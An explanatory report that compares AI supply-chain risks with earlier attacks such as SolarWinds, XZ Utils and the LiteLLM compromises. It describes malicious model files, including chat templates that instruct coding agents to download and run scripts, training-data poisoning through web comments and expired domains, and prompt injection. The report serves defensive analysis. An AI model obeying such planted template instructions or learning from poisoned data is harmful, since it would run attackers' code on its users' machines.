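# Whether the cybersecurity risks of AI differ in kind or only in scale from earlier software supply-chain attacks

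## How software supply-chain attacks worked before AI, and what would count as a difference in kind

A software supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component, tool, update or data source they already trust. The attacker alters one item upstream, and the victims then install it themselves. Russ Cox, who led the development of the Go programming language for more than a decade, defines such an attack in *Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (2026) as "the nefarious alteration of trusted software before delivery", wording he adapted from the journalist Kim Zetter.

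AI systems contain much ordinary software, so attackers can reach their users in the same way. They also contain things that ordinary software lacks, mainly training data, much of it from the public web, and learned numbers that no engineer wrote or can read. Security specialists disagree about how much this changes. If the risks differ only in scale, organisations can extend their existing defences. But they will need replacements for any defences that cannot work on a trained model, however carefully people apply them.

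Even small programs require this kind of trust in a lot of code. Cox, in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, counts 714 commands and 297 packages in the build of Go's main tool, which its developers deliberately keep simple. One component of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, depends on 1,581 packages from 137 modules, many of them from outside the Kubernetes project. An attacker needs only the access of a single package author.

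### Six stages

It helps to follow an attack through six stages:

1. Getting in: the attacker gains the power to change something that other people trust.
2. Staying hidden: the people who maintain that thing do not notice the change.
3. Passing checks: the altered item gets through the tests and verification that its users rely on.
4. Taking effect: the malicious part starts to work on a victim's system.
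5. Spreading: the altered item reaches more victims, or the attacker moves on from the first ones.
6. Being repaired: defenders find the affected copies, remove the malicious part and restore a state they can trust.

What the attacker plants is usually a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition, the trigger, is present.

### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software lets organisations monitor their own networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity*, a 2022 report from the audit office of the US Congress, dates the start of the break-in to as early as January 2019 and notes that the US government later blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. How the intruders got in remains unknown, but SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, from May 2021, lists three likely routes: an undiscovered flaw in another company's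 product, password guessing, or tricking an employee, such as with a phishing email. The intruders spent at least nine months inside the company before they tried anything on Orion. In October 2019, according to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate*, they added empty classes, which are harmless scraps of code, to test whether they could insert anything.

The SolarWinds attackers targeted the build, the automated process that turns source code into the program a customer runs. They never altered the source code that SolarWinds' developers wrote and read. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool the attackers left on the build server. Every second, the tool checked whether Microsoft's build program was running. When it found an Orion build in progress, it swapped one source file for a version containing the backdoor, let the build finish, and put the original back. A developer who opened the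 file before or after the build would have seen nothing wrong. A failed build would have sent engineers looking for the cause, so before each swap the tool compared the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one it expected.

The security company FireEye named the backdoor SUNBURST. Pearce's *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes roughly 4,000 lines of lightly obfuscated code in one named class. An analyst who took the shipped file apart could fairly easily read what the code did.

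The altered file also carried a valid digital signature, a cryptographic stamp that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attackers inserted their code before the signing step, so SolarWinds itself signed the file, on 24 March 2020, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Malware Analysis Report* adds that SolarWinds' legitimate installer put the file in place.

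The code did nothing on a customer's server for 12 to 14 days. Then it checked for antivirus and analysis tools and, if it found none, contacted the attackers through traffic that looked like that of a normal Orion feature. The internet address it looked up contained an encoded form of the customer's domain name, so the attackers could see whose network they had reached and decide whether to continue.

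The SolarWinds attackers mostly chose not to exploit the access they had gained. SolarWinds told the US securities regulator in December 2020 that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used its Orion software and that fewer than 18,000 might have installed the altered version, as Krebs on Security (2020) reported. SolarWinds later put the number of customers actually hacked at fewer than 100, and GAO reports that nine federal agencies were compromised. Some customers had downloaded the update but never installed it. Others ran it on servers without internet access, and only a very small proportion of the rest showed any contact with the attackers' server. SolarWinds based its estimate of fewer than 100 on a sample of network data, and the company has an interest in a low number, though it says that government estimates agree. Limited labour, as well as choice, probably explains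 part of the gap between 18,000 and 100, because FireEye found that the attackers often set up separate infrastructure for each intrusion, and a team can run only so many of those by hand.

Microsoft told Congress that FireEye had installed the altered update. FireEye found the campaign in November 2020 and published its findings on 13 December. Customers could remove the backdoor by installing a corrected version, but the attackers were harder to remove because they had moved on to ordinary stolen credentials and routinely deleted their backdoors once they had another way in. SolarWinds began to build its software in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and to compare the results, so an intruder would now have to compromise all three in the same way.

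### XZ Utils, 2024

The XZ Utils attacker was given access to the code rather than breaking in. XZ is a free compression library widely used on Linux, and in 2021 one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what followed. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch, and then several more. From April 2022, other correspondents, very likely invented, began to complain publicly about the project's slow progress. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby, but the complaints continued. By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time.

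The real target was sshd, the program administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. Its developers are careful about what it depends on, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions (the projects that assemble complete Linux systems) had modified it to load a system library, which in turn loaded part of XZ.

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the backdoor, disguised as sample files for testing the decompressor. The project already held many such files, and had documented for years that many were made by hand and so had no more readable source. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, pointed out that no test used the new files. The instructions for unpacking them were in a build script that Jia Tan put into the packaged release of 24 February but never into the public repository. The script took effect only during the build of a Debian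 or Red Hat style package on a common type of processor, probably to frustrate investigators.

Jia Tan, by then a legitimate maintainer, signed the release, but testers still nearly caught the backdoor. On 4 March, Red Hat's distributions began to report memory errors in the library. Jia Tan responded with a sham fix and then, on 9 March, with version 5.6.1, which contained a repaired backdoor. The backdoor took over the function that sshd uses to check the signature on a login key. The function worked normally for ordinary users, but if the key contained a hidden command from the attacker, the server ran that command without any login, as Cox explains.

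The backdoored versions reached Debian's unstable and testing branches and pre-release versions of Fedora. They got no further because Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on his Debian machine were using too much processor time. A rejected login took 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He traced the delay, warned the distributions on 28 March and published his findings the next day. The attacker had prepared for more than two years, and the backdoored versions had circulated for about five weeks. Cox thinks the backdoor would have reached sensitive systems around the world within a few more months, and nothing in the standard process was going to prevent that.

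Repair was quick by comparison. Debian went back to version 5.4.5 on 28 March, using a version number that made the older code install as an update. Two days later it halted its builds to reinstall its build machines in case the malware had spread to them. GitHub, which hosted the project, disabled the maintainers' accounts and took the releases offline, according to LWN, a Linux news site.

### Thompson's compiler

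Both attackers left traces that a careful reader could find, in the shipped Orion file and in the XZ release archive. Forty years earlier, Ken Thompson, known for his work on Unix, had described an attack that leaves no trace in the source code.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a backdoor hidden in a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the binary code that machines run. The C compiler was itself written in C, so each new version had to be compiled by the previous one. Thompson changed the compiler's source so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password of his. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a compiler. He compiled this source once, installed the binary as the official compiler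 and deleted his changes from the source. Every compiler later built from the clean source was still infected, because an infected binary built it, and the login program stayed open to him "with no trace in source anywhere".

David A. Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation describes a way to check a compiler binary for hidden code. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler of unrelated origin, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect binary. If the two match bit for bit, the binary contains nothing that its source does not account for, unless both compilers carry the same trick. Thompson therefore went a little too far in concluding that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they did not write themselves.

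### What each defence closes

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before the project accepts it. This protects against malicious edits to readable source code. It did not help with SolarWinds, because the malicious code never entered the repository, and the XZ attacker got around it by hiding code in files that nobody can read as text.

Hashes and signatures protect against tampering between the publisher and the user. Cox considers this the closest the field has come to a true success. His modern example of such tampering is XcodeGhost, a doctored copy of Apple's programming tools that circulated on Chinese file-sharing sites in 2015 and added malicious code to every iPhone app that developers built with it. Anyone who checked the download against Apple's signature would have caught it. But a signature shows only who released a file and that nobody has changed it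 since. SolarWinds, which had been hacked, and Jia Tan, who was dishonest, both released malicious software with valid signatures. Debian's hash check did force Jia Tan to publish a new version, because it would have detected changes to an old one.

A reproducible build gives a bit-identical program whenever anyone builds the same source in the same environment. This lets people check that the binary they run came from the source they reviewed. Making a build reproducible takes work, because the time, the machine's name and the names of temporary files tend to end up in the output, but the Go project has done it. Reproducible builds would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because a build of Orion on a clean machine would not have matched the one that shipped. The XZ backdoor would have been harder to catch this way, because the malicious script was in the release archive, and a build from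 that archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Only a build from the public repository, or a comparison of the archive with the repository, would have exposed the difference.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. It helps an organisation work out whether it is affected after someone discovers a bad component, but it doesn't stop such components from getting in. In 2021 researchers found that Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, would download and run code from any web address that appeared in a certain format in a logged message. Nobody had planted the flaw, so Cox classes it as a vulnerability rather than an attack, but the clean-up is the same. Most companies needed weeks or months to find which of their programs contained Log4j and update them, and some needed longer.

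Patching replaces the bad component, and revocation withdraws trust from it, as when a publisher cancels a signing key or a host takes a release offline. Both work best when there is an earlier good version to return to, but it can be hard to tell whether an earlier version is good. Collin's last release of XZ before the attack was 5.4.1, so Debian's fallback, 5.4.5, also dated from Jia Tan's time as maintainer. It was still a reasonable choice because people could read the code and see what had changed.

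### How a model is made

A large language model consists of a modest amount of ordinary code and a very large file of numbers, the weights, which determine its behaviour. Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out more or less random, and the training software adjusts them. It feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and changes the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After a huge number of repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming habits and whatever else helped to predict the text.

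Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or to suit it to one company's work. Once the model is deployed, ordinary software passes it users' questions, often with documents the software has looked up, and handles the output. A system that can also use tools and take actions is called an agent.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) sorts the files in an AI supply chain into symbolic and trained artifacts. Training scripts and configuration files are symbolic, so a person can read them and work out what they do. Weights are trained, and inspection alone does not reveal how they will behave. Data, training and weights are roughly analogous to source code, a compiler and a binary, but source code specifies what a program does step by step, while a training set only influences what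 a model does.

Each step in the process gives attackers an opening that neither Orion nor XZ had:

- Data: a stranger can write a web page that a developer later collects for training. Placing material in a training set so that the model behaves as the attacker wants is data poisoning.
- Weights: an attacker can alter the file, or take an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, fine-tune it for a hidden purpose and publish the result.
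- Deployment: a running model reads text from third parties and may follow it as if it came from the user or developer. This is prompt injection.

AI systems also remain open to the older attacks. Cesarano and Monperrus found that a typical collection of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems pulls in 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code.

### Kind or scale

CISA holds that AI is software and that established security practice still applies. Chuvakin (2025) broadly agrees in *Same same but also different*, expecting Google's existing measures to adapt readily but granting that nobody can review a model by hand. Others argue that trained models break the assumptions behind those measures. Cesarano and Monperrus write that reproducible builds and signed attestations "do not transfer to AI systems", and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt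 injection differs from the older software flaws it resembles. Both sides tend to generalise. Two of the four incidents that open Cesarano and Monperrus's paper involved plain malicious code, one in a software package and one in downloaded model files, so a single answer for all of AI seems too coarse.

A finer test, applied to one defence at a time, is whether an attack on an AI system would still succeed if somebody fully applied the defence that stops the corresponding attack on ordinary software. If it would, the difference is one of kind. If the defence works and only the number of victims, the cost or the speed has changed, the difference is one of scale. This test is the report's own, and neither camp has adopted it.

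Under this test, an attack differs in kind only if it would succeed even when existing software defences were fully applied. SolarWinds was a disaster, but comparing independent builds would have exposed it, so it does not qualify. Likewise, an attack that succeeds because a company carelessly loaded a model file without checking its signature is not evidence that AI risks differ in kind. The test also compares defences by what they establish, not by name. A signature on a weights file establishes exactly what a signature on a program does. It is much harder to determine whether any method can do for weights what reading does for source code. If researchers invent a new defence specifically for models, the risk falls, but the attack still counts as different in kind because the old defence failed.

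An attack on AI can have a clear precedent and still differ in kind, if the defences that worked against the earlier attack do not work against the new one. If the test were instead whether anyone had seen the attack before, almost nothing would be new. In 1974, a US Air Force review of the Multics operating system described a backdoor that would open only on one very unlikely input, a description that also fits the XZ backdoor of fifty years later. But whether an attack is new is a poor guide to whether existing defences can stop it. Thompson's attack startled people in 1984, yet Wheeler found a way to stop it with ordinary software methods.

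## Attacks on the ordinary software around AI models

Anyone who runs an AI model also runs ordinary software, including the library that passes questions to the model, the program that loads the weights, and the servers underneath. An attacker who gets into any of these does not need to tamper with the model itself. This is the starting point for the strongest argument that the cybersecurity risks of AI do not differ in kind from earlier software supply-chain attacks.

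### The argument that AI is software

In August 2023, Christine Lai, CISA's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser there, argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that "AI is a type of software system", so the people who build it should follow the security practices that the rest of the industry already knows. They wrote that programs that open model files should guard against code hidden in those files. Flaws in AI products should get public identification numbers, as flaws in other products do, and bills of materials should list models and the data they depend on. They complain that AI engineers have put off much of this work.

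Weaknesses specific to AI arguably matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. Attackers already know how to exploit unpatched ordinary software, and they can make a model give wrong answers by breaking into the server it runs on.

Lai and Spring expect that some practices will need additions for AI, for instance in how developers manage data. They also discuss adversarial inputs, which are images or other data crafted to make a model misclassify them, so that a car misbehaves on the road or a security camera overlooks an object. They think these resemble, in concept, a long-standing category of security flaw in which programs fail to check their input, but they concede that the two are "practically different".

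This is sound advice on what to fix first, but it doesn't show that the same methods will solve the remaining problems, and the concession suggests that Lai and Spring didn't expect them to solve all of them. The argument about priorities also assumes that the attacker can choose between the server and the model. An attacker who can only put up a web page and hope that a developer collects it for training doesn't have that choice.

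### How much ordinary software there is

Cesarano and Monperrus reached their totals of 11,508 packages and 392 million lines of code by working out which open-source software a typical AI system would use. For each job in such a system, such as storing data, training a model or serving its answers, they had a language model suggest open-source projects. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI company's engineering blog, confirmed that somebody used it in production. The 48 projects they kept depend directly on 4,664 packages, and tracing those packages' own dependencies brought the total to 11,508. The projects, which an operator chooses, contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they depend on contain another 309 million, nearly four times as many.

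Much of this code has little to do with AI. Of the 82.6 million lines in the projects themselves, 51 million are shared infrastructure for tasks such as logging and monitoring, which a large web service without AI would also need.

The figures measure exposure, the number of places where a stranger's mistake or malice could enter. They count dependencies, so they don't show how many of the packages are insecure. Few organisations would run all 48 projects together, and the paper has no comparable count for a large system without AI, so it can't show that AI systems are more exposed. The count is too low in some respects, because it omits the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects and components such as graphics drivers. It would probably also have missed the tool through which attackers reached LiteLLM in March 2026, because LiteLLM ran that tool during its builds and did not import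 it as a package.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* put the library's downloads at more than 95 million a month. LiteLLM sits between a company's applications and its AI providers, so it often has access to all of those providers' API keys, which work like passwords.

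The attack began with Trivy, Aqua's tool for scanning software for known flaws. Aqua disclosed a first intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days. The company explained in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) that an attacker who still held a working token could have copied the new credentials as Aqua issued them. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP hijacked Trivy.

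LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically whenever it built a release. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace what followed to three weaknesses in that process. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a known version, so the build fetched the hijacked one. Every step of the build shared a single environment. That environment also held the long-lived credentials for publishing releases, so Trivy could read them.

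On 24 March the attackers used those credentials to upload two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 soon after. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the infected file. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file, so the code ran whenever Python started, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM.

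According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and SSH keys, encrypted them, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, a domain that did not belong to LiteLLM. It also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters and install a lasting backdoor.

Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, reported the malware. It was discovered because the package crashed inside a code editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). Slow logins had similarly led to the discovery of the XZ backdoor. PyPI quarantined both compromised versions of LiteLLM after about 40 minutes.

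Users who had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version were safe. So were those who ran the official container image (a package of the program and everything it needs), because LiteLLM pinned the dependencies inside it. People who ran the standard install command during those minutes without naming a version got the malware, and so did people whose other software installed LiteLLM the same way.

In August the security company CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 exposed organisations and called the LiteLLM attack the biggest supply-chain attack ever, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*. CloudSEK stressed that exposure does not prove a break-in. The claim that the attack was the biggest is also doubtful, because nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers may have installed the altered Orion software. But removing the LiteLLM package did not end the danger,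 because stolen credentials work until their owners cancel them.

### LiteLLM, October 2026

LiteLLM then tightened its release process, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Releases went through a private repository and through trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads only from a registered build process with short-lived credentials. LiteLLM also signed its container images and allowed only one account, tied to one office laptop, to publish.

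A mistake in May let an attacker get past all of this. On 27 May someone committed a configuration file to a public repository, and the file contained the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service for running agents. The team flagged the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key, according to LiteLLM's own analysis as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the service and took a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. With owner access, the attacker ran build jobs written to leak secrets and obtained two more engineers' tokens.

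LiteLLM had also just relaxed its rule about the laptop so that two engineers could send customers bug fixes every day. For the time being, any two engineers could start and approve a release between them, and the attacker could now act as both. On 21 October the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection on the code and change the release instructions, then approved the release with a second token and deleted the logs with the third. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that the altered instructions took the source code from a repository named Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the genuine BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. LiteLLM said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0.

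PyPI offered that version for a little under two hours, and the doctored container images stayed up for about two and a half. The security company Wiz reported about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. The malware again ran every time Python started. Besides the usual credentials, it searched for the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude, and for the AI provider keys stored in LiteLLM's database. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials gave access to. Wiz linked this to a form of theft in which criminals run AI services at their victims' expense.

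LiteLLM first suspected that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had left GitHub tokens in LiteLLM's logs, which would have given AI a more direct role in the attack. In its analysis published on 23 October, LiteLLM instead attributed the attack to the key that nobody had cancelled.

### The same steps outside AI

Little in either attack depended on LiteLLM being an AI product. TeamPCP had used the same method to hijack Trivy and tools from Checkmarx, another security company, and neither Checkmarx nor the company behind Trivy makes AI models. Attackers had also poisoned releases of popular packages before. In August 2025, they published eight malicious versions of Nx, a tool that developers use to build and test software. The versions stayed up for five hours and 20 minutes, and thieves then used stolen GitHub tokens to expose the victims' private code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's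 *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*. The Nx malware made AI assistants on the victims' machines search for secrets, but the attackers didn't need AI to get the malware onto those machines.

The remaining steps have precedents in SolarWinds and XZ. The malicious code in LiteLLM's March packages was missing from its public repository, as Jia Tan's build script was from XZ's. In October the attacker altered the build and let the genuine publisher sign the result, as the SolarWinds intruders had done.

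Attackers also seem to target AI packages and other packages in the same campaign. In May 2026, a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud poisoned more than 170 packages on npm, the JavaScript index, and two on PyPI, one of them the official library of the AI company Mistral. The accidental flaws in LiteLLM are also of old types. One was an SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a program's input. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* quotes the security company Check Point as saying that two others "belong to well understood classes of security error".

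### Malware in model files

A model file can carry malware even when there is nothing wrong with the model. The best-known method uses pickle, a common Python format for saving data. A pickle file consists of instructions for rebuilding saved objects. Those instructions can call other Python functions, including ones that run system commands, so loading the file is enough to run whatever code its author put there. ReversingLabs, a security company, calls pickle "a not-so-novel exploitation target", and a Word document with a malicious macro works in much the same way.

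In February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models containing malicious code on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face scans uploads for such code, but Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains how two models got past the scanner. Their makers placed malicious instructions early in the pickle file and a deliberately broken one after them. The scanner reported an error at the broken instruction and missed the malicious ones before it, but a victim's machine would have run those before reaching the error. The two models may have been a researcher's demonstration, but they apparently stayed online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

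The problem continued after the improvement. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, the pseudonymous researcher halaali198 (2026) reported in March 2026 a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that was disguised as a language model but contained no weights. It had been downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it.

Two newer formats, safetensors and GGUF, avoid pickle's weakness because they store the weights as plain data, with no instructions to run on loading. Attackers have still used GGUF files in attacks. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the security blog malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. It examined 572,184 chat templates, the small scripts that arrange a user's message into the form a model expects, without running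 any of the models. It found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total by the next day.

Two of the five models came from the account Mir2k, which had attached a Windows program to the end of each file, after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models doesn't read past the weights, so the models loaded and responded normally. On 26 November Mir2k changed the templates to make the models begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, a Windows command language. If the user pasted that line into PowerShell, it extracted and started the hidden program, which stole browser passwords, recorded keystrokes and mined cryptocurrency. According to iXBT's *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), chatting with the model alone infected nobody. In the other three models, the template contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script.

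*免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had taken down all five models by 29 November, when the count stood at 2,807. On 2 December, ThreatRoundup repeated malspark's statement that all five were online on 27 November, but malspark had published its findings before the removal.

Neither count is the number of victims. People who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that would launch it, and people who downloaded one later still had to paste the command. Five in 3.27 million is also not the rate of malicious models on Hugging Face, because the scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden programs and would have missed a backdoor trained into the weights.

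Attackers can also fake download counts. In May 2026, a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) found that the repository contained a script that downloaded password-stealing malware. In less than 18 hours, the repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, which HiddenLayer considered "almost certainly artificially inflated", Infosecurity Magazine reported. Hugging Face disabled the repository, and The Hacker News (2026) listed six more with a similar script.

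GitHub, which mostly hosts ordinary software, has the same problem. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026) describes a campaign that linked at least 3,501 Hugging Face pages to 1,559 GitHub repositories, whose owners had given one another about 340,000 stars. The attackers advertised cheating tools for the game Roblox and told visitors to copy a command and run it in Windows. Mir2k used the same trick with models, except that the command appeared in a chat window.

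### What known defences would have stopped

Existing defences would have stopped every one of these attacks. Before the March attack, LiteLLM could have pinned the Trivy scanner to a version it had checked, or run Trivy without access to the publishing credentials. LiteLLM's customers who had pinned their dependencies were protected.

The October attack is a harder case because LiteLLM had by then adopted many of the recommended measures. Its signatures helped no more than SolarWinds' had. Cancelling the leaked key in May would have closed the attacker's way in. Even with the key still active, anyone who built version 1.107.0 from the official source code on GitHub, which was clean, could have seen that the result did not match the published package, if the build was reproducible. Automatically checking the repository name would have been simpler and would also have led a customer to reject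 the release, because the build records for the container image named the repository with the extra hyphen instead of the real one.

Companies that waited a day before installing any new release would also have avoided the malicious versions, because PyPI withdrew them within two hours on both occasions. Dholakia and Jaff had planned such a delay for LiteLLM's own dependencies. But a delay can't work for everyone if defenders rely on early users to notice the malware. McMahon, for example, found the March attack because he had the package on his machine.

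Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in seven months, which shows how rarely anyone applies these defences in full. The SolarWinds and XZ attacks showed the same for ordinary software, so the LiteLLM compromises are evidence about security practice rather than about AI.

People can refuse model files in pickle format and accept only formats that store plain data. To avoid fakes like the privacy filter, they can check that a release comes from the developer's own account and ignore its popularity. The Mir2k models got past antivirus programs and pickle scanners, but they were not hard to detect. A GGUF file has a definite place where the weights end, so a program can check whether anything follows, and a person can read the template before using the file. Malspark published a free tool, gguf-radar, that makes both checks and can produce a clean copy of an infected file with identical weights.

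## Poisoned training data

The clean copies that gguf-radar produces have the same weights as the infected originals, so they keep anything harmful that the model learned in training. An attacker can teach the model something harmful by writing text that a developer later trains on, without touching the model file or breaking into anything.

### Spam filters, worms and search engines

People attacked learning systems in this way long before language models. Anyone who emails a user can add to the training data of a spam filter that learns from that user's mail. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley exploited this in SpamBayes, a free filter that scored messages by the words in them. Their simulated attacker sent junk mail full of ordinary words. Once the filter trained on those messages as spam, it treated those words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail. The filter became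 useless when the attacker's messages made up only 1% of the mail it trained on.

Around the same time, researchers attacked systems that wrote worm signatures automatically. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and a signature is a pattern that a network can use to recognise and block it. These systems collected suspicious traffic and looked for patterns the samples shared, so an attacker who added misleading samples could make them produce signatures that missed the worm. Search engines had a similar weakness because they rank a page partly by the links that point to it. Spammers built networks of pages that linked to one another to raise their rankings.

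Nelson's group also proposed a defence that trained the filter with and without each new message and discarded any message that made the filter worse. This caught the broad attack but missed messages aimed at blocking one particular future email, because they did no visible harm to the filtering of other email. The defence was also practical only because a word-counting filter takes so little computation to train. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) puts the cost of training a large AI model in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so nobody can train one with and without each suspect document.

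Data poisoning is an old problem in machine learning. Language models make it more serious because they learn from far more text written by strangers than spam filters did, and people use them for many more tasks.

### From a web page to a model

A web page's path into a model starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages it finds. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. Other software strips out menus and layout to leave plain text, and filters then discard pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written. Developers use the remaining text for pre-training, the long first stage of training.

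Each training passage shifts the model's weights only slightly, so one odd passage among billions has almost no effect. But if several hundred passages put the same strange continuation after the same rare phrase, their shifts add up, and little else in the training set counteracts them because the phrase hardly occurs elsewhere. Later fine-tuning, which usually uses more carefully chosen examples, can weaken what the model learned from the poisoned passages but doesn't necessarily remove it.

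The SolarWinds backdoor consisted of specific lines of code that an analyst could identify. Those lines did harm only when a customer's server ran them, and a version of Orion without them did not have the backdoor. Training software, by contrast, reads a poisoned document as data rather than running it, and no particular part of the finished weights corresponds to the document. A developer might still find it in the stored training set, but deleting it there would not change a model that has already learned from it.

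Website owners and commenters thus become suppliers, although they have no agreement with the developer and may not know their text is being used. Rescorla lists training data sources as a separate party that can make an AI system misbehave, alongside the company that trains the model and the outside systems the model uses.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of an attacker's text would get through all these steps. They studied public comment sections, where an attacker can add text to other people's websites. They took pages from Common Crawl, replaced the comments with their own, and ran the pages through the openly published filters behind Dolma 3, a training set for the Olmo family of models.

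| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives the extraction of plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

An attacker who tried pages at random would need to attempt about 190,000 to get 250 documents into the training set. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. About 4% of comments that appear on a crawled page survive the remaining steps, so an attacker who picked suitable pages would need roughly 6,300 comments. The filters did little to single out poisoned comments. They assess whole pages, and pages with poisoned comments passed nearly as often as pages with ordinary ones (5.5% against 7.2%).

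These figures probably overstate somewhat what an attacker could achieve. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites. Instead, they tried automated tools on their own test copies of WordPress, the software behind most of the comment sections they found. The tools could post without logging in, but many real sites moderate comments or block bots. The big AI companies also use private filters that may be stricter. Graf and colleagues tested online advertisements too, and found that this route doesn't work at all, because the text of an advertisement never appears in the version of the page that Common Crawl saves.

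### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most earlier researchers assumed that an attacker could already change the training set and studied the damage that would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) were the first to demonstrate that an outsider with very little money could change web-scale datasets, and they found two ways to do it.

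One way to poison training data is to buy expired domains that an image dataset links to. Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and captions, because sharing hundreds of millions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright problems. Each user then downloads the pictures afresh. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and change the pictures at its addresses, even though the list stays the same. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

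"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports that researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset they studied and logged the incoming requests. They served no images, but they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

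The other route uses Wikipedia snapshots, which developers train on. Wikipedia produces them on a published schedule, copying articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict almost to the minute when it will copy a given article and change the article just before. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on the live site within minutes, but the edit stays in the snapshot for good. The researchers estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way.

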